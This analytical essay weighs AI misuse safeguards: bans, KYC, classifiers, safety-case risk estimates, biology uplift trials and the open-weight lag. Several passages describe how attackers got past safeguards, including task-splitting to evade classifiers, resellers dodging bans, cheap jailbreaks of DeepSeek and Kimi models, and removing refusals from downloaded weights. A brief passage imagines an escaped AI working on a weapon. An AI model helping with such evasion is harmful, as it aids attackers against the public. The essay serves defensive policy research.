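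Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through partners that retained no data. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results. In Greenblatt's calculation, catching an attacker once ends the attempt. Here a ban delayed the operator by a few days, though the delay might have been much longer if opening an account had required a passport.

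Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a dangerous strain of bird flu. If a monitor had a 5 percent chance of catching each dangerous query, independent of the others, it would flag one after about twenty, on average. But the researcher used older, weaker models with lighter safeguards, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. The classifiers succeeded in keeping the researcher away from the stronger models, but the calculation applies only where a company monitors for the problem.

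In a third case, a reseller served more than a dozen customers through one account and sent tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. When a dozen people share an account, the AI company can't easily tell how many dangerous queries each has made, and banning the account may only send them to another reseller.

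The last two cases involved toxins, and Anthropic's classifiers let most of the work through by design. They are meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were specialists studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that classifiers cannot reliably detect intent in such technical work, and that it can safely offer help with advanced biology only to people it has vetted. Greenblatt's position is similar, but he wanted vetted users monitored just as carefully.

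The cyber cases show another problem with identity checks, which is that attackers can use someone else's account. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A KYC check on that account would have identified the company. OpenAI's physical passkeys make it harder to take over a person's login, but they don't stop software from using a stolen API key. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks. A monitor that judges each query separately would have the same difficulty, and sending more of those queries would not make detection much more likely.

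Greenblatt was right that AI would make hacking labour cheaper, but it is less clear that this makes cybercrime easy to contain. One affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Still, the cases in Anthropic's report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, so the report gives little evidence about how well the company's strongest safeguards work.

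### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

If bans delay attackers without stopping them, a company needs to know how long the delay lasts and how many attackers will give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate both. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Google DeepMind also plans to use safety cases for misuse, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

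In this method, experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests succeed and how long that takes. Banning the testers would interrupt the experiment, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the KYC checks.

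The developer then estimates the expected harm per year as

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. Safeguards work by delaying success. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would otherwise ask for ten a day. If evading the safeguards and bans adds 50 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the chance of success that used to take 10, and many people may not persist that long. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model available, subtracts the risk with no model at all, and gets the model's contribution.

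This lets a company compare O'Gara's and Greenblatt's proposals. Better robustness and stricter identity checks both add time, and the company can ask which adds more for the money. It also helps the company decide how fast it must react. In one simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a company that promised to fix or restrict the model within one month would have had time.

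Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause serious harm. The same problem applies to Greenblatt's calculation. Clymer and colleagues also model the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000 who works alone for at least two weeks. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some with state support, and several used resellers who dealt with the bans for them.

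## Does the danger come through company-run models?

Safeguards on a company's model reduce risk only if the model would otherwise help an attacker do something they could not do without it. O'Gara expected models to reach that point in biology within a few years. He also expected the most dangerous models to be closed ones that outsiders could query. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports him on what models know about biology, but is much weaker on whether that knowledge helps a novice in a laboratory. Closed models still lead open-weight ones by roughly eight months.

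### What AI adds in biology

The chatbots that Kevin Esvelt's students jailbroke named possible pandemic pathogens and gave general advice on obtaining them. O'Gara admitted that this might be no more use to a terrorist than a textbook, so his first premise relied on Dario Amodei's forecast. Amodei had told Congress that AI systems could already fill in, incompletely and unreliably, some of the steps that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. He saw a substantial risk that, without suitable safeguards, AI systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

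Models improved on written tests about as fast as Amodei expected. The UK AI Security Institute found that they overtook people with biology PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 they scored up to 60 percent higher. The institute also had non-experts write instructions for a virology experiment. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those using AI as for those with only the internet.

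Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices could have gotten more out of the models. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

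The results were different for laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI or with only the internet. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus, and the models they used ran without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

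The trial had only nine successes, too few to measure AI's effect on completion precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI making success about a quarter as likely to making it 2.6 times as likely. There were some signs of a benefit. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks, and 69 percent of them succeeded at one core task, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, though chance could explain that difference. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that estimate was also compatible with no benefit.

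The UK institute reported more worrying results. In its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That link may exist because keen participants both use the model more and work harder. Hong and colleagues looked for such a link in one task and found no clear one.

METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that the trial's result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the post's author helped run the trial. The author warned against reading too much into the result. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them work out what was going wrong. People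 may get better at using these models, and the models may come to require less skill to use.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Experts already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. The biology cases in Anthropic's September threat report also involved working scientists. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks called them examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic had not claimed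 that the scientists intended harm.

AI companies began treating the danger as serious before anyone had shown it in a laboratory. By April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high" level of biological risk, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly because its own trials had found that its models helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Yet SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that when Esvelt and other scientists showed reporters alarming chatbot answers in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. These positions are compatible, since a company can take precautions against a danger it cannot rule out.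 But a company also has an interest in playing down any particular answer.

Amodei was therefore roughly right about knowledge, but turning knowledge into a working weapon looks harder than his testimony might suggest. This doesn't much weaken O'Gara's case for starting early. METR's author thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because the classifiers now in use probably took teams of engineers months to build.

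### How high a priority is misuse?

Greenblatt also disagreed with O'Gara about priorities. He doubted that misuse through an API was the best problem for many altruistic people to work on, even if safeguards turned out to be hard to build.

He argued that cybercrime and mass persuasion would take a huge number of queries, so society would probably notice them well before the damage was equivalent to 10 million deaths. Governments could then heavily restrict access to powerful models. He thought such restrictions would do fairly little harm, because he expected them to be needed for less than ten years before AI made human work obsolete. He also considered people using models for AI research banned under a future pause. The public might not notice that in time, but companies could find it by checking random samples of their traffic.

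A biological attack might give no such warning. Greenblatt doubted that competent AI help would make an attack that killed more than 100 million people much more likely in absolute terms. He argued that attackers would still have to do physical experiments, and that few reasonably competent people want to kill as many others as possible. He acknowledged that many people who know more about biology than he does disagree, partly for reasons they consider too dangerous to publish. The laboratory trial later gave some support to his point about physical work, but it did not examine how many people want to cause a pandemic.

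Greenblatt accepted O'Gara's answer that the essay had not ranked anyone's options, and apologised for a comment that did not directly address the essay. They still disagreed about how many people should work on misuse, which O'Gara had not tried to settle in the essay.

Another comment in the thread pointed out that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about AI systems escaping human control and causing one. The reply was that an escaped system could work on a weapon for months, using tens of thousands of queries and its own expertise. A terrorist has to know what to ask, solve the problems that the model can't, and get past the company's monitors. Someone who accepts this can believe, without contradiction, that misuse is manageable and that an escaped system could still cause a catastrophe.

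One commenter told Greenblatt that he had left out perhaps the best reason to care about misuse, its effect on policy, since governments will restrict dangerous models only if somebody demonstrates the danger. The reply was that tests of dangerous capabilities provide this evidence, and that building countermeasures doesn't particularly help. That seems right about defences, but research on robustness also includes attacks. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards helped bring about the model's suspension, even though the bypass was minor by Anthropic's criteria. Attacks can evidently prompt a government to act, though not always in proportion to the danger.

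Greenblatt was confident that society would respond in time, but restricting APIs does little against people who run a model on their own computers. Governments did notice the problem, as he expected. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people.

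Attackers could be running a stolen model. When a commenter raised theft, Greenblatt clarified that he was discussing only misuse through an API and that preventing theft seemed very useful to him. O'Gara's argument also covers only misuse through an API. For many purposes, though, an attacker doesn't need to steal anything.

### The lead over open-weight models

The best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. In late 2025 the UK institute put the gap at four to eight months, using outside data. CAISI (2026), its American counterpart, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind in April 2026. The model was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

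An average can hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 percent on CAISI's cybersecurity test, compared with 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of expert-level physics, chemistry and biology, the scores were much closer, at 74 and 79 percent. These results give some reason to think the lead is smaller in biology than in hacking, although the science questions don't measure the ability to help build a weapon.

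In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, introduced Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models at developing exploits and attacking a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Uren's title was therefore premature, but the open models were improving quickly. The best open-weight model a month earlier had averaged only 11.

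The value of an eight-month lead depends on the danger. If harm keeps growing as models improve, the newest closed models will always be able to do some things that open ones cannot, and their safeguards will continue to matter. But if there is a level at which a model can guide a novice through the whole process, safeguards on closed models protect people mainly until an open model reaches that level. The UK institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer, because society can use it to strengthen other defences. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which came out around the end of the laboratory trial. People can probably now download a model that helps a novice as much as the models of mid-2025 could.

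The safeguards on open models are weak even against people who don't modify the weights. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's own API. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. But three attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area, and the jailbroken model remained nearly as capable. One attack took about 15 minutes and reused a published jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could block that jailbreak on its own servers, but not in copies people have already downloaded.

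The security company Mindgard similarly got two Kimi models to give its researchers advice on biological weapons and assassinations, the BBC reported in Vallance (2026), *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*. Mindgard wrote to Moonshot in July and again a week later, but heard back only after the BBC asked for comment in September, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Moonshot replied that its models had refused a high proportion of such requests in its own tests. That is compatible with Mindgard's finding, just as DeepSeek's perfect record on direct requests is compatible with FAR.AI's.

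Better refusal training would not solve this, because someone who has the model's weights can train the refusals away with far less effort than it would take to teach a model the biology. They can also switch off any separate monitor.

A more promising defence for open models is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which should be harder than undoing its training to refuse. In 2025 the UK institute described early evidence that filtering can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but said it was unclear how precise and effective it would be in practice. O'Gara had pointed out that a model may still work out dangerous facts from harmless textbooks. An attacker might also give the model the missing documents to read. Filtering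 suits biology better than hacking, because a model that is good at programming has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). How much this helps depends on whether users can restore those abilities with further training.

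### Who can query the strongest models

O'Gara also assumed that malicious people would be able to query the most powerful closed models. Companies have restricted some versions of these models and sold others. Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted organisations, but anyone who can open an account can query Fable, the same model with more safeguards. The assumption therefore holds for Anthropic's best commercial model.

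An attacker can also choose between companies, so strong safeguards on one model do little to stop someone who can get the same help from another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

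Comparing well-defended models with all the others is more useful than O'Gara's comparison of closed models with open ones. When one company makes its model more robust, it protects people only from harms that no poorly defended model could help cause. This gives donors a reason to fund published research, which every company can use, over work that stays inside the company with the best defences. Published research would help less if the companies with weaker defences already know how to build better safeguards and have chosen not to pay for them. The UK institute found that safeguards depend mostly on a developer's effort and spending, which suggests that this is often the case. If so, a legal minimum standard might achieve more than another research grant.
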